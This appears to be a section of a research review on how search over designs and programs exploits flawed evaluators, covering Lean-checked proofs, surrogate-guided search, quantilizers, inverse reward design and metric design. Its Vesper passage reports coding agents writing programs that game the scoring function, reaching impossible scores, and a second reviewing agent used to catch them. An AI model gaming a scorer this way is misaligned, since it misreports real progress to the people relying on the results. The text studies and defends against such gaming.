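A commenter, Brendan Long, replied that a user can try every phrasing when they already know the right behaviour, but that safe use requires knowing beforehand what the model will do. This is slightly unfair to Hoang, whose first definition worked and who tried others only to find a shorter one. But Hoang knew which word to define because 20 games had already shown the problem, and in ordinary use the first run may be the one that matters.

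### Proofs that a computer checks

In mathematics, people can remove this kind of ambiguity almost completely. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that every step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A proof search can therefore use an evaluator that accepts a proof only if it establishes the formal statement. Unless the kernel has a fault, searching harder doesn't make that evaluator less reliable.

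Some of the largest AI results of 2026 come with such proofs. OpenAI released one in October for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and proved the main result in Lean, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). A reader can confirm that the result is true without following the proof, by checking that the formal statement, including its definitions of words such as "smooth" and "sphere", means what topologists mean.

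That check can fail in small ways. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might write it in Lean as the statement that for every N, there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with p − q ≤ 2. This is too weak, although it looks right because two different primes above 2 can't differ by less than 2. Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) stops at zero, so 7 − 11 is 0 and the pair 7 and 11 qualifies. The statement is then little stronger than the claim that there are infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved. A search would quickly find a valid proof, and Lean would accept it.

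Such a mistake is easier to find than a fault in a flow simulator, because the statement is usually far shorter than the proof and anyone can test it on small cases. Trying 7 and 11 is enough here. Mathematicians can also write the statement in two independent ways and use Lean to check that they are equivalent.

A correct statement can still leave out part of what people want. Bäuerle and colleagues point out that mathematicians value explanation and insight as well as truth, and a long proof that nobody understands provides little of either. Practical questions also depend on assumptions about the domain. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, with proofs that Lean had checked. One described a new attack. A panel of cryptographers had to assess separately whether the encryption standards now in use were still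 safe. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack did not break the main American standards, but expected the attack to improve.

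## Trials of remedies: checking against reality, limiting search and changing the score

Checking a protein or a battery requires a slow and expensive test, unlike checking a proof in Lean. Liu and colleagues ran their search on green fluorescent protein without such a test, and the surrogate's score rose while the measured fluorescence fell. Laboratory measurements of many variants already existed and would have exposed the problem early, but the search did not use them.

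### Letting real tests decide

Janus, the system that Liu and colleagues built in response, still uses surrogates, but only to decide which candidates to test. It searches for programs in the same way as AlphaEvolve, with some extra steps:

1. A language model writes new candidates by editing programs that have already passed a real test.
2. Several surrogates score the new candidates, which then wait in a pool.
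3. At regular intervals, Janus sends one candidate to the real evaluator and throws away the surrogates' predictions for it. Only a real score can get a program into the archive or make it the new best.
4. From time to time, the language model also rewrites the surrogates, and Janus refits them to the real results.

The surrogates are themselves short programs. The language model writes their equations and conditions from its knowledge of the subject, and the numbers in them are fitted to real results. This helps when results are scarce. One test was to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts losing packets. Losses stay near zero until the network is full and then jump, a pattern that a general-purpose model can hardly guess from a dozen results. All the surrogates were fitted to the same 12 simulations. On eight new networks, the language model's formula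 misplaced the jump by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of tested sender numbers, compared with 2.1 for the best conventional surrogate.

Janus tests the candidate with the highest priority, which is

w₁ps + w₂pσ + w₃η

where s is the predicted score, p the predicted chance that the program is valid, σ the uncertainty of the prediction and η a measure of how unusual the program is. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and p is 0.9 for two candidates. A familiar program with s = 0.8, σ = 0.05 and η = 0.1 gets a priority of 0.46. An unusual one with s = 0.6, σ = 0.4 and η = 0.5 gets 0.48, so Janus tests it first despite its lower predicted score. If the prediction is wrong, Janus has lost one test, and the result improves the surrogates. It also sends some candidates straight to the real evaluator, in case all the surrogates underrate the same good program.

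Liu and colleagues compared Janus with the same search without surrogates. The table shows how many real tests each needed to reach 99 per cent of the final improvement from the search without surrogates.

| Task | Plain search | Janus | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-charging schedule for a battery | 82 | 32 | 61% |
| Managing a queue in a network | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Device that sends two colours of light to different outputs | 48 | 40 | 17% |
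| Feeding and cooling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Restocking shops with perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average saving is 59.1 per cent. If each battery test took four days, as it does with a physical cell, 50 fewer tests would save 200 days.

However, the "real" tests in all five tasks are simulations. The battery evaluator simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures, then uses a formula to predict how long the battery will last. Janus protects a search against errors in the surrogates, but not against errors in that formula. It may find the formula's errors sooner because it searches more efficiently. The network and restocking tests also use the same random events for every candidate, so a program can adapt to those events, much as Drela's airfoils adapted to the tested conditions. Running the winners on new random events would provide a held-out check and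 take little compute.

Adding a surrogate does not always help, even when candidates must still pass real tests. A standard statistical surrogate did worse than no surrogate in four of the five tasks. The real tests kept bad programs out of the archive, but the surrogate wasted many of those tests on poor candidates.

How Janus chooses its surrogates also matters. It favours those that correctly identify the best few programs. When Liu and colleagues instead chose surrogates by rank correlation over all programs, the final improvement fell from 656 to 405 per cent on the light-splitting device, but only from 6.0 to 5.8 per cent on the network queue. Each figure comes from three runs, but the direction of the effect matches the chip and language-model results, in which overall correlation was a poor guide to how a proxy performs under selection.

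Janus uses 1.8 to 4.5 times as many tokens per real test as the plain search. This extra computation is not worthwhile for a matrix check that takes less than a millisecond. Janus also depends on a good language model. With a weaker one, it was behind the plain search on average during the battery task, although it finished ahead.

### Cautious surrogates when no new tests are possible

When a team has only past results and can't run new tests during the search, uncertainty about a design is a reason to avoid it, because the team can't check the prediction in time.

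Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train a surrogate to be pessimistic in the places where a search would go. During training, they repeatedly start from known designs and take 50 small steps in whatever direction raises the prediction. They then adjust the surrogate to make this quantity as small as possible:

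α × (average prediction for the designs reached − average prediction for known designs) + ½ × (average squared error on known designs)

The first part lowers predictions for designs that look better than they should, and the second keeps the surrogate accurate on the data. The number α sets the degree of caution. If it is too small, the search still exploits errors, and if it is too large, the search never leaves the known designs. The final search starts from the best known design and also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions.

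Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α and under several assumptions about the network and the true function, the average prediction for designs reached in this way is no higher than their average true value. Individual designs can still be overrated. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good designs, since a surrogate that gave every new design a very low score would satisfy the bound.

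This was the only method whose result beat the best known design on all seven test tasks. The contrast was clearest on a task to design the body of a simulated robot. Searching with an ordinary surrogate produced a robot that scored 0.293, although the best one in the data already scored 0.565. On a DNA-binding task, the ordinary surrogate did slightly better than the cautious one (0.977 against 0.945), though the difference is within the spread between runs.

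On green fluorescent protein, one of the seven tasks, the ordinary and cautious surrogates both reached 0.864, compared with 0.789 for the best known protein. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' example, but Trabucco and colleagues started their search at the best known protein and ran it for only 50 steps, so it had less opportunity to go wrong. The "true" brightness also came from a neural network rather than a laboratory, and learned models supplied the true values for two other tasks.

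The reported scores are also generous because each method proposed 128 designs and was scored only on the true value of the best one, even if the other 127 were worthless. To get this performance, a team would need to test all 128, more designs than Janus needed to test on any of its tasks.

Caution can also hinder a search. *ROMO* (2023) points out that conservative surrogates work well when the search starts near the top designs. But a search that starts from mediocre designs must pass through unfamiliar ones to reach good ones, and a surrogate that lowers the score of every unfamiliar design may prevent this.

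Conformal prediction adds caution by attaching a calibrated confidence level to each prediction. In *Confidence is the key* (2026), van Weesep, Chankeshwara and colleagues use it to design cyclic peptides, ring-shaped chains of amino acids that could become drugs if they can get through cell membranes. The method trains a classifier using 6,876 peptides of known permeability, setting some aside for calibration. It then computes two numbers for each new peptide. P₁ is the share of permeable calibration peptides that fit the label "permeable" no better than the new one, and P₀ is the same for the label "non-permeable". If P₁ is above 0.2 and P₀ below 0.2, the new peptide counts as confidently permeable. The method rules out the correct label at most about 20 per cent of the time, provided the new peptides come from the same source as the calibration set. A search does not meet this condition,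 because it selects peptides for their unusually high scores.

When the score was the classifier's plain probability, the average probability of permeability rose from 0.51 to 0.87 over 350 rounds, but the average P₀ fell only from 0.35 to 0.23, still too high for a confident label. The most successful alternative gave a peptide one point if it met both conditions and half a point if it met one. After about 150 rounds with this score, half of the valid peptides were confidently labelled permeable.

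This is weak evidence that the peptides were better. The conformal predictor that set the score also evaluated the results, and when the plain classifier evaluated them instead, the plain score produced more hits. The two scores also did not differ significantly in how many confidently permeable peptides they produced.

The formula has a deeper limitation. For any single model, P₁ and P₀ depend only on the classifier's own probability, so the confident label is just a well-chosen cut-off on that probability. A peptide that the classifier gets wrong with near-certainty is therefore labelled confident too. The method averages ten models, so it can catch peptides on which they disagree, but not mistakes they share. Van Weesep and colleagues suggest measuring similarity to known molecules instead. Their score was at least useful as a warning to chemists not to rely on the classifier for peptides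 of 9, 11 or 12 amino acids, where the confident share never reached half. All the experiments took place on a computer.

### A second agent that reads the code

In program search, an exploit of the evaluator is often visible in the program's code. Vesper, a search system from the Japanese company NEC, uses a second language-model agent to review programs after the evaluator has scored them. The agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents of later candidates.

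Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested Vesper on one problem, placing 26 circles in a unit square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the reviewer flagged 7.8 per cent of them, or 16.6 per cent if the agents could also look up earlier attempts. When the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini wrote them, the reviewer flagged none. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models cheat more, but they compared only two models, with two runs per set-up.

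They don't report how many exploits the reviewer missed or how many honest programs it rejected. The miss rate matters a great deal because an exploit usually outscores every honest program, so a single missed exploit can win. At the lower of the two exploit rates, a run produces about 26 exploits. A reviewer that catches each exploit with 90 per cent probability, independently of the others, has a 6 per cent chance of catching all 26. At 99 per cent, the chance is 77 per cent.

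For this problem, discarding impossibly high scores was much simpler than using the reviewer and worked equally well. The areas of the circles can add up to at most 1, so the sum of the radii can't exceed √(26/π), or about 2.88. Without the reviewer, GPT-5.2-Codex produced programs with scores above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining program scored 2.63599, the same as the best one with the reviewer. With the smaller model, the reviewer lowered the best score from 2.63586 to 2.62721, which they attribute to the tokens it used. A reviewer should be more useful where nobody knows the highest possible score, or where an exploit raises the score only a little.

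### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how strongly a search selects, as do soft best-of-n and the stopping rule based on the angle between proxy and goal. It ranks the designs in a trusted starting distribution by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for cases where the score leaves out something people care about, as MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015).

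A quantilizer keeps only the top-scoring fraction q of designs and chooses among them in their original proportions, so no design becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the harm that the score overlooks averages at most c over the starting distribution, it therefore averages at most c/q over the quantilizer's choices. In the worst case, as Demski and Garrabrant explain, all the harm lies in the top-scoring fraction.

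Suppose scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the overlooked harm averages 0.02 per design in the same units.

| Designs kept | Average score | Highest possible average harm | Guaranteed average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| Top twentieth | 2.06 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
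| Top thousandth | 3.37 | 20 | −16.63 |

The guarantee is strongest at about the top 5% and soon becomes useless beyond that. The true value might keep rising, because the harm may be elsewhere, but nobody could rely on that.

Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It makes a design at most n times as likely, so picking the best of 100 has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer that keeps the top hundredth. The quantilizer's average score is a little higher, at 2.67 compared with 2.51. Taylor proved that no other rule has a better guarantee under these assumptions, as Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

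The assumptions are hard to meet, since someone must know that a random design from the starting distribution does little harm on average. The online post *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to expect this when the starting distribution consists of human demonstrations: a teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. In a toy example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, the average true reward before any selection is 0.31. When the proxy overrates rare, poor outputs, mild selection raises the true reward to 0.67, but stronger selection lowers it to 0.40. Even mild selection lowers the true reward if the proxy overrates an output that is already common.

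The guarantee also requires that the effects the score overlooks are all harms. If the score can omit benefits of any size too, large benefits on some designs may cancel large harms on others, so a low average no longer limits the harm. Carey shows that in that case no quantilizer that selects at all has a guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only a single choice. If a program quantilizes ten successive steps, keeping the top tenth each time, a harmful sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

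Another drawback is that a quantilizer never returns a design outside the starting distribution. If engineers drew a thousand brackets, a quantilizer that keeps the top hundredth chooses among ten of them. This excludes the half-millimetre arm, but also any surprising design that would have worked.

The experiments so far are small. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a grid on which one faulty square registers a reward of 1 but is worth nothing, while one, two or four good squares are each worth 0.9. An ordinary learning program settled on the faulty square. Quantilization, which here means choosing at random among the high-scoring squares, helped avoid this. It can help more when there are more good squares, since such a choice is worth 0.45 on average with one good square and 0.72 with four.

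Carey tested quantilizers on two simple control problems and a pinball video game, using between 380 and 3,835 human demonstrations. A program that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three. In one case, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, so it leaned and fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximising in every environment, but imitating the demonstrations without any selection did somewhat better still in two of them, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot, by keeping the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. One likely difficulty is the shortage of examples, since the top 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is only four games.

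### Treating the objective as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, doesn't take the written objective literally. Designers write an objective with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations and poor evidence elsewhere. By Bayes' rule,

P(goal | objective, situations) ∝ P(objective | goal, situations) × P(goal)

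The first factor on the right is large if maximising the objective in those situations serves the goal well.

Suppose the engineer who wrote the shelf-bracket problem had only arms between 20 and 40 millimetres high in mind. The goal may be the lightest arm that can bear the stress, or the lightest one that also doesn't buckle. The 40-millimetre arm buckles only at about 350 newtons, well above the load of 200, so both goals lead to the same bracket within that range. The objective is therefore no evidence of which goal the engineer has, and if there was a 10 per cent chance that buckling mattered before the search saw the objective, there is still a 10 per cent chance afterwards. The 80-millimetre arm would save a few cents' worth of steel, but a collapsed shelf might cost 100 euros. A 10 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of 10 euros, so a cautious search stays at 40 millimetres.

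Carey describes the aim as performing well on a class of measures that the designer might plausibly have meant. The method can't help if the list of possible goals leaves out buckling. Its best-known tests also take place in small grid worlds, where the program learned to avoid lava that wasn't on the map its designer had seen. In design search, an engineer who thinks of buckling can usually just add the constraint. Inverse reward design is more useful when there are too many possible concerns to settle one by one.

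### Secret, random and varied metrics

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) collects ways to make a metric harder to game. It supports its advice to schools, companies and universities with reasoning and examples rather than trials. Several of the ideas also apply to design search, though not always for the same reasons.

Keeping a metric secret, as with exam questions, stops people from preparing for it. For a search, the equivalent is a held-out check. Manheim warns that people gradually infer what a secret metric contains, and recommends changing it after use. A held-out check similarly becomes less effective with repeated use. If a team runs a hundred searches and keeps the design that does best on the check, it has started to select on the check as well.

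Manheim also suggests choosing a metric's weights at random to make gaming less rewarding. With a simple weighted sum, this doesn't work on average, because an exploit that adds ten points to one component earns the same expected reward under random weights as under fixed weights equal to their averages. Random weights can still discourage risk-averse people, but this effect doesn't apply to a program. Randomness helps when it changes what the evaluator examines. The airfoil search with randomly shifted speeds had slightly better results than the one with fixed speeds, because no bump could suit every possible speed.

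Using several metrics helps only if they have different flaws. If three evaluators each overrate one design in a hundred, all three will overrate the same design only one time in a million if their errors are independent, but one time in a hundred if they share the same flaw. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects, which doesn't stop pupils who cheat on every test.

Another option is to choose the metric after seeing the results. Manheim objects mainly that this is unfair to the people being assessed and damages trust. Candidate programs are not owed fair treatment, so a design team can use secret, random or late-chosen metrics more freely than an employer can. The team must still avoid choosing whichever metric favours a design it already likes.

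### Rewarding difference

Novelty search drops the objective and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried this in 2011 with simulated robots in a maze, where the obvious score, the distance to the exit, led robots into dead ends. On the harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the search based on distance found it in 3. The score measured distance correctly but guided the search poorly, so the experiment doesn't show that novelty search prevents exploits. In a space as large as all possible programs, a search for novelty alone could also keep producing new kinds of useless program.

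Quality-diversity search combines the two aims. MAP-Elites, the best-known version, divides designs into cells by features that the user chooses and keeps the highest-scoring design in each cell. If the cells are ranges of arm height, the 80-millimetre bracket wins its cell but can't displace the 40-millimetre one, and an engineer who sees both may notice the problem. This limits how far an exploit can spread. In one of Oved and colleagues' runs, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit, which couldn't happen if they had to occupy different cells and the exploit worked in only one. But the method still uses the flawed score to pick the winner in each cell, and someone has to choose among the cells.

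Ishibashi and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's archive combines MAP-Elites with islands. Vesper uses only islands. On the circle problem, Vesper scored 2.63599 and AlphaEvolve scored 2.6358. This comparison can't show what MAP-Elites contributes, because the two systems also differ in their language models and in how they write programs.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Real tests | Likely loss of performance | What the team must know | Tried on |
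|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janus | 3 to 100 to match a plain search | Little, but more computing | A trustworthy expensive test | Five simulated engineering tasks |
| Conservative surrogate | None during the search, up to 128 after it | Good designs far from the data | Past results and a suitable degree of caution | Seven benchmark tasks |
| Conformal scoring | None during the search | Fewer distinct valid molecules | Calibration data that resemble the new designs | One property of peptides |
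| Reviewing agent | None | Tokens spent on reviews | What counts as an exploit | One geometry problem |
| Quantilizer | Enough to bound the average harm | Anything better than the best ordinary designs | A safe starting distribution | A grid world, two control problems, pinball |
| Inverse reward design | None | Good designs in unfamiliar situations | A list of possible goals | Grid worlds |
| Secret or varied metrics | At least one per extra check | Little | Several measures with different flaws | Airfoils, for random test conditions only |
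| Quality-diversity search | One for each cell worth comparing | Effort spread over many cells | Which features matter | Mazes, for novelty search |

Quantilizers, inverse reward design and novelty search have been tested mostly on toy problems, and the reviewing agent on a single puzzle. Janus, conservative surrogates and conformal scoring have been tested on realistic design problems, but the final evaluation in those trials was done by computer too.

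Remedies that appear to need no tests often depend on tests done beforehand. In the quantilizer example, an average harm of 0.02 could mean that one design in a thousand does harm of 20 and the rest do none. To be 95 per cent sure that no more than one design in a thousand is harmful, a team would have to test about 3,000 random designs and find no harmful ones, whereas Janus needed 180 tests for all five of its tasks.
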